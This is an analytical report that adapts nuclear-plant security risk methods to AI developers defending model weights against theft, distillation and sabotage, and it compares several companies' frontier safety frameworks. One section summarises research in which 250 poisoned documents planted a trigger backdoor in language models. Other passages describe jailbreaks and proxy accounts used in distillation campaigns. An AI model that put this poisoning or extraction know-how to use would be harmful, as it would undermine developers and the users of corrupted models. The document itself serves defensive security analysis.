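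*Methods for the Enhancement of Security Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Huning and Harrison, 2021) describes how the IAEA advises governments to draw up a design basis threat. Officials use the national threat assessment to identify groups with the motive, intention or capability to commit a malicious act. From that list they derive the representative attributes of a hypothetical attacker, which they then modify to take account of policy. This last step shows that a design basis threat is a decision about which attackers the operator must be able to defeat, rather than a forecast of who will attack.

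RAND's classes of operational capacity could serve a similar purpose for AI developers. A developer that chose OC3 would still have to decide what to assume attackers know about its network, and that assumption can change which defence is best, as Brown and Cox's example showed. The question is also unsettled in nuclear security. Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025), who want US regulators to make more use of P_E, say in *Advancing Nuclear Security* that somebody still has to define reasonable limits on what attackers are assumed to know about a site.

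One objection to the design basis threat is that defenders will prepare only for the attacker it describes. Once a plant can defeat the specified number of attackers, it meets the regulator's requirement, and the design basis threat gives its operators no reason to find out what would happen if two more came or if they used an unlisted method. Huning and Harrison similarly argue that because officials choose the accompanying scenarios in advance, analysts largely skip the first question of any risk assessment, which is what can go wrong. The assessments of US nuclear plants after 2001 lend the objection some support, since meeting the official standard did not guarantee negligible risk.

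Huning and Harrison suggest borrowing the master logic diagram from reactor safety. The analyst starts with the harm and works backwards through the events that could lead to it. For an AI developer, the harm might be that somebody else has a working copy of the weights. The branches below it would include a bribed engineer, a stolen backup and a compromised supplier, as well as a network intrusion.

 

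The design basis threat is still worth keeping, because a regulator needs a fixed attacker to hold many sites to the same test, but it is better used as a minimum. Once a site has calculated its P_E for the official attacker, its analysts can repeat the calculation for stronger and different ones, as Pickrell and colleagues say sites may do if they wish. If P_E falls from 0.9 to 0.8 when the number of attackers doubles, the operator has some margin for error. If it falls to 0.2, testing against only the official threat would have missed a serious weakness. AI developers have a further reason to repeat the calculation, because AI is making attackers more capable.

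### The Monticello pilot

A pilot study at Monticello, a nuclear plant run by Xcel Energy, shows how analysts calculate P_E. The software company RhinoCorps completed the study in June 2025 under contract to Sandia, and Pickrell and colleagues describe the method.

RhinoCorps built a computer model of the plant's buildings, terrain and security equipment. Xcel supplied the attack scenarios, which it based on the design basis threat and past exercises. It also supplied its defence plan, including the guards' weapons and their actions before and after an alarm. The program then simulated each attack. Whenever the attackers passed a sensor, the program randomly determined whether the sensor detected them. When attackers and guards came near each other, it did the same for whether each side noticed the other, opened fire, and hit. The guards won a run if the attackers failed to complete their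 objectives. RhinoCorps ran each scenario 250 times, or until the share of wins reached a 95% confidence interval.

Because these runs include detection as well as fighting, the share of wins already reflects both P_I and P_N, and the analysts do not have to multiply them. They reduce the share slightly to allow for the limited number of runs:

P_E ≈ (wins ÷ runs) × (1 − 1 ÷ (2 × √runs))

With this formula, 250 wins in 250 runs give a P_E of only 96.8%. Pickrell and colleagues regard this as built-in caution and advise the NRC against adding much more when it sets a pass mark. However, the formula is stricter than necessary for an excellent defence and slightly too lenient for a weaker one. A standard 95% lower bound is 98.8% for 250 wins and a little under 76% for 200 wins, where the formula gives 77.5%.

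These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the model. If the program overstates how quickly guards notice intruders, ten thousand runs will make the result more precise without correcting the error. Huning and Harrison report that the IAEA cautions against relying on simulations alone, because they can miss practical aspects of the response and important parts of an attack. Pickrell and colleagues want operators to check simulations against live exercises, in which guards fight a mock attack with simulated weapons.

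Live exercises are too expensive to repeat hundreds of times. For plants with fewer than 33 results, Pickrell and colleagues propose a different estimate of P_N, (wins + 0.5) ÷ (tests + 1), which the analyst then multiplies by the probability of detection. Four wins in four exercises give 0.9 and three give 0.7, so a single loss could decide whether a plant passes.

Pickrell and colleagues do not publish the pilot's results because they contain proprietary and security-sensitive information, so outsiders learned very little about Monticello's security. The pilot left out the likelihood and consequences of an attack, so it produced P_E but not a conditional risk. It also covered only attacks that Xcel had thought of.

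Under current US rules, an operator that voluntarily improves its security may have to maintain the improvement indefinitely, which discourages improvements. Pickrell and colleagues propose that the NRC set a minimum P_E and let operators who stay above it change their plans without lengthy review. They expect this to save money, and the sponsors' enthusiasm for the pilot should be judged with that purpose in mind. The pilot shows that the calculation is feasible at a working plant, for roughly $250,000 per model by the paper's estimate. No simulation can establish whether a plant with a P_E of 0.95 would really stop 19 attacks out of 20.

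In the process behind the proposal, analysts at US nuclear weapons sites average P_E over a set of baseline scenarios to get an overall result for each target. Averaging would be a poor choice for AI developers. Three scenarios with a P_E of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.50 average 0.80, but Ek expects attackers to choose the path and time that seem to offer the best chance of success, and an attacker who finds the third scenario faces a P_E of 0.50. Path-analysis programs such as SAVI, developed for the US Department of Energy, avoid this problem by searching a map of the site for the path with the lowest P_I.

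### Conditional consequences in accident analysis

US nuclear regulators also use conditional figures for C, although they developed them for accidents. *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, Appendix H to the NRC's regulatory analysis guidelines (NUREG/BR-0058), explains how to estimate the harm from accidents that badly damage a reactor core. NRC staff published a draft in April 2021 and then prepared a final version for the Commission's approval (NRC, 2021).

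Analysts sort the possible releases of radioactive material from a nuclear plant into groups, then estimate the consequences for each group, assuming such an accident has happened. They present four measures: the risk of early death for a person living near the plant, the risk of fatal cancer, the total radiation dose to the surrounding population, and the economic cost outside the site. An AI developer would need its own measures, and money may not be the best one for every kind of attack.

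The NRC then multiplies the conditional consequences by the frequency of each accident to get a risk per reactor per year, a step that security analysts cannot take. In an analysis of ways to reduce releases from certain boiling-water reactors, the expected cost within 50 miles was about $99,000 per reactor per year with no changes and about $29,000 with the most effective options. The NRC could compare that saving of $70,000 a year with the price of the equipment.

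The frequencies are uncertain even for accidents. In the same analysis, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the estimated risk differed by more than a factor of ten, largely because nobody knows exactly how often strong earthquakes occur. The conditional figures also depend on assumptions. When analysts assumed that one phase of the emergency response would last a year instead of three months, the estimated cost outside the site rose by a factor of about 1.6 for the largest releases.

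Loss estimates based on accidents can be too low for attacks. Ek warns against treating a safety analysis as a complete list of sabotage targets, because an attacker can defeat systems that would not plausibly fail by accident and can use explosives to spread the damage. An AI developer that estimated sabotage losses from past hardware failures would have the same problem, because a saboteur can wait for the moment when a failure would do the most harm, and hardware rarely fails at that moment by chance.

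The figures can also be too high if the operator has time to recover. Yadav and colleagues point out that the usual method counts the defence as failed once the attackers destroy their target, although plant staff might still prevent damage to the core. They simulated four attacks, all more severe than the design basis threat, on a hypothetical plant with portable pumps and generators. The portable equipment cut the probability of core damage from 33% to 4% in one attack, but only from 18% to 13% in another. This changed the most dangerous of the four attacks from the first to the second, so a plant that ignored recovery would have strengthened its defences against the wrong one. Checkpoints give AI developers a similar chance to recover from sabotage, but developers cannot recall stolen weights.

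### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the theft of weights described above would cause a loss of $10 billion and that P_I is 0.6. Suppose also that the security team stops the thief in 80% of the cases in which it acts in time, so P_N is 0.8.

P_E = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Conditional risk = (1 − 0.48) × $10 billion = $5.2 billion

The limit on outgoing data raises P_I to 0.9 and P_E to 0.72. The thief's chance of success falls from 0.52 to 0.28, and the conditional risk falls to $2.8 billion. The upgrade saves an expected $2.4 billion each time somebody attempts the theft.

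Suppose the limit costs $120 million a year, mostly because it slows down the developer's own researchers. Dividing the annual cost by the saving per attempt gives the break-even attack frequency, the number of attacks per year above which the measure is worth its cost:

Break-even attack frequency = $120 million ÷ $2.4 billion = 0.05 a year

That is one attempt every 20 years. The developer's managers now need to decide only whether they expect attempts more or less often than that, and an expert who would refuse to estimate a rate may be willing to answer that question.

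The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss, which could plausibly be much smaller or larger than $10 billion.

| Loss from a theft | Saving per attempt | Break-even attack frequency |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $240 million | 0.5 a year (one in 2 years) |
| $10 billion | $2.4 billion | 0.05 a year (one in 20 years) |
| $100 billion | $24 billion | 0.005 a year (one in 200 years) |

A developer that expects an attempt about once a decade should buy the upgrade if a theft would cost $10 billion, but not if it would cost $1 billion. Better estimates of the consequences can therefore improve the decision as much as better intelligence about attackers.

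The frequency of attack still matters in a break-even analysis. If the loss is $10 billion, the upgrade is worth between $2.4 million and $2.4 billion a year over the range in the previous section, from one attempt in a thousand years to one a year. A measure with the same effect would be worth buying at any frequency in that range if it cost $1 million a year, and at none if it cost $3 billion. At $120 million, the decision depends on a judgement about the attackers. The method is most useful for identifying cheap measures that a developer should adopt without further argument.

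The simple product P_I × P_N can exaggerate the benefit of a late alarm. Snell and colleagues give a more exact formula, which takes each alarm in turn, multiplies the chance that it is the first to detect the attacker by the chance that the responders then arrive in time and win, and adds up the results. Suppose the team stops the thief 95% of the time after the login alarm, 72.5% after the alarm on bulk reading, and only 50% after the alarm on outgoing data, when it has to hurry. Before the upgrade, P_E is still 0.48:

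P_E = (0.2 × 0.95) + (0.4 × 0.725) = 0.48

The 0.4 is the chance that the login alarm fails and the second alarm works. After the upgrade, the third alarm has a further 30% chance of being the first to detect the thief, which adds 0.3 × 0.5. P_E rises to 0.63 instead of 0.72, the conditional risk falls only to $3.7 billion, and the break-even frequency is 0.08 a year, or one attempt in about 12 years. A developer that had calculated with the simple product might have bought the upgrade because it overestimated the saving by 60%.

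Both versions assume that thieves try equally often, and in the same way, before and after the upgrade. The limit on outgoing data is worth more if it deters some of them, and less if they turn to bribing staff.

### Comparing defences and comparing targets

Conditional risk is most reliable for choosing between defences of a single target. Suppose the developer instead spent the same $120 million a year on a better response team, which would raise P_N from 0.8 to 0.95 and leave P_I at 0.6. P_E would be 0.57 and the conditional risk would be $4.3 billion. The better team would save $0.9 billion per attempt, while the limit on outgoing data would save $2.4 billion. Even a team that never failed would save only $1.2 billion, because 40% of thefts would be complete before it could act.

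If expected loss is attack frequency times the probability of success times the loss from a theft, the limit on outgoing data is the better purchase whether thieves try once a year or once a century, and whether a theft would cost $1 billion or $100 billion. Frequency and loss multiply the benefit of both options equally, so they don't affect which is better. To choose between them, the developer needs only the probability that an attack succeeds under each option, estimated for the same attacker by the same method. This comparison doesn't show whether either option is worth the money.

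Comparisons between targets are much less reliable. Ek suggests using information about risk to balance protection across all the targets at a facility. That works if the same attackers would be equally willing to go after each target, which is a reasonable assumption for two vaults holding the same material but a poor one for an AI developer's different assets. Suppose that, after the upgrade, the weights have a conditional risk of $2.8 billion, and that an attack on the data centre's power supply would succeed 70% of the time and cost $1 billion, for a conditional risk of $0.7 billion. The conditional risk for the weights is four times as high, but if saboteurs attack the power supply more than four times as often as thieves go after the weights, the power supply accounts for the larger expected loss each year. A rival that wants a copy of the model and a group that wants to stop the training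 run have different reasons to act, and conditional risk does not measure how many of either exist.

The developer also cannot add the two figures to get its total risk. The sum, $3.5 billion, is the expected loss if one attack of each kind takes place at unspecified times. It would grow whenever an analyst thought of another scenario, even though the developer would be no less safe. An insurer setting an annual premium needs an expected loss per year, as does a regulator comparing the danger from an AI developer with other dangers to the public. Neither can calculate that figure without estimating how often attackers will try.

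## Measuring the consequences of stolen weights

The $10 billion loss in the worked example was an assumption, and the break-even attack frequency depended heavily on it. Nuclear analysts can begin estimating a loss with the radioactive material in a reactor and the people who live nearby, but the theft of a model does no physical damage that an analyst could use as a starting point.

### What determines the loss

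An analyst first has to know what the model can do once a thief has removed its safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that a release of weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. A thief also escapes the monitoring and account bans that apply to the public version. Tests of the public version with its refusals intact therefore understate the capabilities a thief would get.

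The thief's computing power matters a lot for some harms and hardly at all for others. A group that wants help with a pathogen needs to run only one copy of the model for a few weeks. A state that wants to search foreign networks for flaws around the clock needs to run many copies at once, and a state that wants the model to carry out AI research may need a large data centre.

The consequences also depend on what the thief intends to do with the model. A criminal who tried to sell public access to it would compete with the developer, which can probably run the same model more cheaply and might recognise the stolen copy by its response to a hidden test phrase. A state that used the model secretly for intelligence work would have neither problem. Someone who published the weights out of conviction would let anyone use them for any purpose.

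Nobody can recall a copy, but other models can overtake it. Once anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards, the stolen one adds little. For harm that builds up steadily, a rough estimate is

Loss from a theft ≈ extra harm per month × months until others have the same capability

If a stolen model caused $500 million of extra harm a month and others caught up after eight months, the loss would be $4 billion. If the thief took a late checkpoint three months before release, those months would count too, and the loss would rise to $5.5 billion. Multiplying monthly harm by the number of months works badly for harm that comes all at once, because an epidemic that starts in the second month would not end when a rival publishes a similar model in the eighth.

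### Measures that rank thefts differently

Replacement cost is the easiest measure to obtain because most of it is in the developer's accounts, but a developer whose weights have been copied does not need to replace them. The training cost measures what the thief saves and leaves out whatever the thief does with the model. The choice of measure can determine whether a security control is worth buying. In the earlier example, limiting outgoing data cut the thief's chance of success by 24 percentage points for $120 million a year. If the loss is the nearly $200 million that Google's Gemini Ultra reportedly cost to train, the limit prevents an expected loss of $48 million per attempt and is worth buying only if thieves try more than 2.5 times a year. With the earlier example's loss of $10 billion, one attempt in 20 years was enough to justify the limit.

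Months of lead lost is a better measure of what a competing company or state gains. It requires estimating how long the competitor would have taken without the theft, and it is of little use for terrorists, who are not competing to develop frontier AI. For them, analysts try to estimate how many more people could carry out a biological or cyber attack, or how much more likely an attempt would be to succeed.

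The figures below are invented, but the three thefts are all plausible.

| Stolen model | Training cost the thief avoids | Months of lead lost | Added capacity for biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model already on sale | $1 billion | 3 | Small |
| Specialised biology model | $20 million | 1 | Large |
| Unreleased model that speeds up AI research | $400 million | 9 | Very small |

Each theft is the worst on one measure. Stealing the biology model does the least harm on the first two measures, but it would worry a health ministry most. To combine the measures, someone would have to decide how many dollars one month of national lead is worth, and how many months of lead equal a given chance of an epidemic. US nuclear regulators keep deaths, radiation dose and economic cost separate when they analyse accidents. An AI developer can do the same, and base each model's level of protection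 on its worst score.

The measures also differ in whose losses they count. Most of the harm from a stolen biology model would fall on people with no connection to the developer, so a company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on protecting the model.

### How Google ties security to capability

Frontier developers mostly define capability thresholds, test whether a model has reached one, and assign a security level to each threshold, rather than estimate what a theft would cost. In its current framework (version 3.1, April 2026), Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them as the minimal capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Google adopts the goals of RAND's security levels but not the concrete measures RAND lists. It also adds a level, SL2+, which extends SL2 with protection against insiders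 and well-resourced non-state attackers.

| Capability | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Helps actors with low to medium resources cause severe chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm | SL2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but those who gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Helps substantially with high-impact cyber attacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation can limit the harm |
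| Systematically changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Has sped up AI progress substantially | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though much of the speed comes from the systems around the model |
| Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more powerful AI |

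The first entry compares who would benefit from a theft with who could carry it out. A state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that coaches amateurs, and the amateurs it would help cannot break into Google. In terms of conditional risk, Google observes that both the chance of success and the consequence depend on the attacker, which is an improvement on using a single figure for the loss from theft.

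The reasoning fails if someone other than the thief ends up using the model. Suppose a state steals such a model and never misuses it, but there is a 5% chance that the weights later leak from its systems or that an official sells them. If wide availability would cause an expected $200 billion of harm, the theft still carries an expected loss of $10 billion. An employee who publishes the weights would cause the same harm without any hacking. Google's extra measures at SL2+ include a dedicated insider-risk team and background checks, which partly address the risk from employees, but Google has not addressed the risk of leaks or sales after a state steals the weights.

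Sperisen and colleagues found that AI systems have made offensive hacking far more accessible to novices, so the assumption that people with few resources are bad at stealing weights is also less safe than it was.

For cyber capability, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, and some of those states could steal it. Its case for SL2+ depends on what happens after a theft. Defenders can use AI too, and a developer can give them a new model before anyone else. But they would have to use it in time, and they have no reason to hurry if they don't know about the theft. If the thief takes a checkpoint before release, the attackers have the model first. This seems the weakest of the five entries, especially since Google also says that security can hold back innovation but doesn't say by how much.

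Google may accept a lower security level than the table lists if its security matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored earlier versions of twelve companies' policies, warned that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards collectively, since every company could cite the others. It gave each of the twelve less than 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, because the policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the new version, welcomes SL2+ but finds that Google still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

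Timing is another weakness. Google runs early-warning tests so that it can respond before a model reaches a threshold, but it says it may not decide on specific measures until the model reaches it, which would be too late for measures that take years to build.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's tiers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy works on a similar principle. When a model reaches certain capability thresholds, Anthropic has to upgrade to stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, which include a security standard. An earlier revision split the threshold for AI research into two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress.

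Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the company had previously promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the ASL-3 protections still apply and must now cover insider threats. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry, along with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive. EgoistAI's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* dates version 3.1 to 2 April 2026.

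Google considers its recommendations effective only if the entire field applies them. This is persuasive when several companies have equally capable models, because a thief can steal from the least protected company, and the other companies' security then does not make the public safer. It is much less persuasive for a company that is ahead, because no other company has an equally capable model to steal, so the leading company's own security determines whether a thief gets one.

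OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds: High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Under version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, a High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This distinction is useful for assessing theft because a thief can take an unreleased model.

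*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, sets out the consequences in more detail. High capability in biology and chemistry, cyber operations or AI self-improvement triggers security controls, and the commentary lists only those controls for self-improvement. OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capability. That became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability, which it confirmed in September. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was by then rewriting the framework. OpenAI also announced that it was monitoring Astra for risky actions in all its agentic uses, including training and evaluation, and would recommend security controls to outside testers. Such monitoring mainly guards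 against the model's own actions and does not cover a stolen copy run elsewhere.

The three companies therefore sort the consequences of theft into tiers, but they have no common unit for measuring them. A model that speeds up research might need SL3 at Google and High controls at OpenAI, and outsiders cannot tell which company expects the larger loss. These differences matter more now that laws in the European Union and California refer to the frameworks.

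### If open models soon catch up

Anyone can download the weights of open models. If those models match the frontier within months, a theft gives the thief only a head start, and a developer could reasonably question spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to prevent it.

Google accepts a version of this argument. It may lower its security recommendation for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker protection, because extra security would bring little benefit. This reasoning is sound for any capability that is actually available elsewhere, since guarding a model at SL4 makes little sense if anyone can download an equally capable one.

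A short lag, however, only reduces the loss in proportion. At $500 million of extra harm a month, a three-month lag gives a loss of $1.5 billion and a twelve-month lag gives $6 billion. The limit on outgoing data would then break even at about one attempt every three years with the shorter lag, or one every twelve years with the longer. This fourfold difference in the lag matters less than the uncertainty about monthly harm, which could easily be a factor of a hundred.

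Analysts also have to choose the right lag. An average across general tests can hide large differences between capabilities, since an open model that matches the frontier in coding might be well behind it in biology. Comparisons of release dates leave out the time a model spends inside the company before release, when a thief could already take it. Even a short lag helps the public because it gives vaccine developers and software companies time to prepare for what everyone will soon be able to do, and a theft takes away part of that time without their knowledge.

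Marginal risk can understate overall risk. If ten companies have similar models, each can correctly say that losing its own would add little, although the ten together pose a serious danger. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's new Risk Reports as an attempt to be candid about this. They are meant to cover the overall risk from a model even where it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

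### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

A competitor can also acquire capabilities by distillation, which requires only the other model's outputs. Toner (2026) stressed in testimony to the US Senate that the technique is routine. Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and academics often distil commercial models in their research.

The US government objects to large-scale distillation that violates developers' terms. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a formal warning about the practice, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale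 Distillation Campaigns …* (2026).

The agencies assess that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They also assess that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The companies reach American models through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They share premium subscriptions among teams of developers and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Some also extract a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. The agencies conclude that distillation significantly shortens the companies' development times and lowers their training costs. They call DeepSeek's published training cost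 of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

The agencies' dates call for caution. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1's release to early 2025. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain why GPT-5 is on the list, but not the mid-2025 end date. Token counts also measure only how much text the companies collected, which is a poor guide to how much capability they gained.

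Developers have better evidence of distillation than of theft, because every distillation request passes through their own systems. Fox News reported Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy customer could also produce. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported an increase in extraction attempts around the end of 2025. A limit on outgoing data designed to stop the theft of weights would not stop distillation, because ten billion tokens of plain text take up roughly 40 gigabytes, around a hundredth the size of a multi-terabyte model.

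The agencies recommend watching for suspicious patterns of use, sharing information between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes how providers can look for accounts that run day and night without human pauses, and can quietly send suspects to a less capable model. Providers have to be fairly sure of their suspicions, because a wrongly flagged customer would pay for worse answers without knowing why.

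A competitor gains less by stealing a model's weights if it can already learn much of what the model does through distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers. This matters mainly for models already on sale, because a competitor cannot distill a model that the developer has not yet offered to anyone outside. A competitor that uses distillation still has to pay for a training run and usually gets a weaker model. Distillation also captures only what the original will reveal. A public model that refuses questions about pathogens passes on little of that knowledge unless somebody gets around the refusals, whereas a thief with the weights can remove them.

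The advisory also weakens the argument from open models. The agencies say that Moonshot AI used significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights are open. If distillation helps open models keep up, how far they lag depends partly on their developers' access to frontier models. A developer that blocked distillation would probably lengthen the lag, which would make its weights worth more if stolen. An analyst who assumes that distillation will be blocked should therefore not assume that open models will follow as quickly as before.

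### When a few months matter most

A four-month lead can grow once models can carry out AI research. Suppose a leading developer's model makes its research run five times as fast, while a rival four months behind works at the ordinary pace. After four months, the rival reaches the point where the leader started, but the leader has made 20 months' worth of ordinary progress.

If the rival steals the model on the first day, draws level with the leader, and has enough computing power to work three times as fast, after four months it will be 12 months past the leader's starting point. The theft has then gained it 12 months of progress, compared with four if both had worked at the ordinary pace. The gain could be smaller, because the weights do not include the leader's training methods and may not be enough to bring the rival level. If it first had to make up the missing four months, it would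 end up eight months past the starting point. An open model released after four months would come too late to cancel the advantage, because the rival would already have used the stolen model to go further.

Google applies this reasoning in its top tier. It thinks a model that can automate AI research could let someone with enough computing power quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities, which could be catastrophic without an effective defence. The speed-ups in the example are guesses, though, and a chip shortage or slow experiments could limit them. Google's point about research acceleration also applies here to some extent, because a thief needs the surrounding software and workflows as well as the weights. But a thief who can copy the weights may well be able to copy the software.

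A small criminal group would not have the computing power to run enough copies of a stolen model to automate a research programme. A leading state would, and the leading states are also the ones capable of RAND's OC5 operations. Because those who would benefit most from the theft are also those best able to carry it out, Google's own test points to SL5 for this threshold, but Google recommends only SL4. If SL5 is still unachievable for models connected to the internet, as Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024, a developer that reaches the threshold could keep the model on isolated systems and give up the revenue from customers, or keep selling access and accept that a determined state might take a copy.

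## Measuring the consequences of sabotage

The loss from sabotage depends on what stops working, how long repairs take, and whether the developer notices. It has little to do with what a thief could do with the weights, because a saboteur takes no copy. Isolating a model from the internet makes it harder to steal, but does not keep a training run going when the power fails.

### Three harms and their measures

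| Harm | What the attacker does | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost availability | Disables power, cooling or buildings | Compute-days lost and time to repair |
| Openly damaged work | Destroys checkpoints or training data | Work lost since the last clean checkpoint |
| Concealed corruption | Alters a model without the developer's knowledge | Number and importance of uses before discovery |

A compute-day here means one day of a site's full output. The number of compute-days lost is the share of capacity disabled multiplied by the days until repair. A developer loses 15 compute-days if a fire disables a quarter of a site for 60 days or if a cooling failure stops the whole site for 15 days. But after the fire it can probably keep working on the remaining chips, while the cooling failure stops everything, including service to customers. Analysts should therefore also report the time to repair.

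The cost of sabotage is easiest to estimate when the damage is obvious. Suppose a training run costs $5 million a day, an attacker wipes the machines on day 60, and the last clean checkpoint is from day 53. The developer has to spend $35 million to repeat seven days of computing, plus the cost of getting the machines running again.

Concealed corruption costs more because the developer keeps training the corrupted model. If an attacker corrupts the same run on day 40 and the developer finds out on day 60, the developer has to repeat 20 days of computing at a cost of $100 million. That figure assumes the developer knows when the corruption began and still has a checkpoint from day 40. If investigators can say only that it began between day 25 and day 40, a careful developer goes back to day 25 and repeats 35 days, which costs $175 million. If the developer kept only the last ten days of checkpoints,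 all of them contain the corruption, and it has to repeat all 60 days at a cost of $300 million.

If the developer never finds the corruption, it repeats nothing. Measured in computing, this is the cheapest outcome of all, although the developer is now selling a corrupted model. The loss is the harm that the deployed model does:

Loss ≈ number of affected uses × average harm per affected use

Computing costs can't be used to estimate how many answers sabotage would affect. Suppose the model answers 10 million requests a day for 200 days, or 2 billion in all. A flaw that puts insecure code into one answer in 100,000 would affect 20,000 answers. A hidden behaviour that only the attacker knows how to trigger might affect just 50, but those could matter more than the 20,000 if they all went to users inside a defence ministry.

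Thiergart warned about slow sabotage, in which a developer wastes resources on an underperforming model. This may not harm users at all. If a saboteur secretly made a year of training 10% less effective, the developer would lose the equivalent of about 36 days, or $180 million. With no incident to investigate, it might conclude that its researchers had been less productive that year.

### How little poisoned data an attacker may need

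Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in a model's training data. Attackers can use it to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Developers train on huge amounts of text from the public web, which outsiders can edit, so an attacker may not have to break into anything.

Earlier researchers mostly assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

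The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect, even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. In smaller experiments, the researchers fine-tuned existing models, which means giving them a shorter stage of training that shapes how they respond to requests. There too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The poisoned models also scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability, so a developer could not count on routine testing to detect the poisoning.

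These results are good evidence that size alone does not protect a model, at least up to 13 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence that someone could sabotage a frontier model. Frontier models are far larger, and Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, none of which involved an AI agent taking harmful actions. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the safety training that follows, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The researchers say they did not demonstrate an attack from start to finish.

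Poisoning also makes it harder to define a clean checkpoint. In the main experiments, the poisoned documents were scattered at random throughout the training data. If a developer found 250 documents scattered this way in a 100-day run, the model would probably have trained on at least one of them on the first day. Strictly speaking, almost no checkpoint would be clean, and repeating the run would cost nearly $500 million. Because 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor in the experiments, the developer might instead go back to about day 40, when the model had trained on about 100, and save $200 million. The developer would then be relying on a threshold measured on much smaller models with one kind of backdoor, and assuming that it had found every poisoned document.

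### The March 2026 attacks on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, during the United States' war against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* calls this possibly the first time anyone has targeted such facilities in a war.

Amazon said drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) wrote that drones or missiles struck all three, but Amazon's account is more specific. Kahn also reported that the attacks forced the facilities offline and disrupted banking and payments. Amazon described structural damage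 and disrupted power delivery, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Firefighting also caused water damage at some sites, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE* (2026). Amazon expected recovery to be "prolonged".

A single attack can damage the building, the power supply and the computers together, and the site then stays out of action until the slowest repair is finished. An analyst who estimated the chance of each failure separately, as one might for accidents, would miss that all three can happen at once.

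After Iran attacked its cloud sites, Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. A bank can usually do that if it has prepared. A frontier training run needs a very large number of closely connected chips, and its developer may have no other site big enough, so the same damage could delay the run for much longer than it would delay a bank. The attacks are also limited as evidence about AI developers because the sites provided general cloud services and Iran attacked them in wartime. The US military ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud, but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations.

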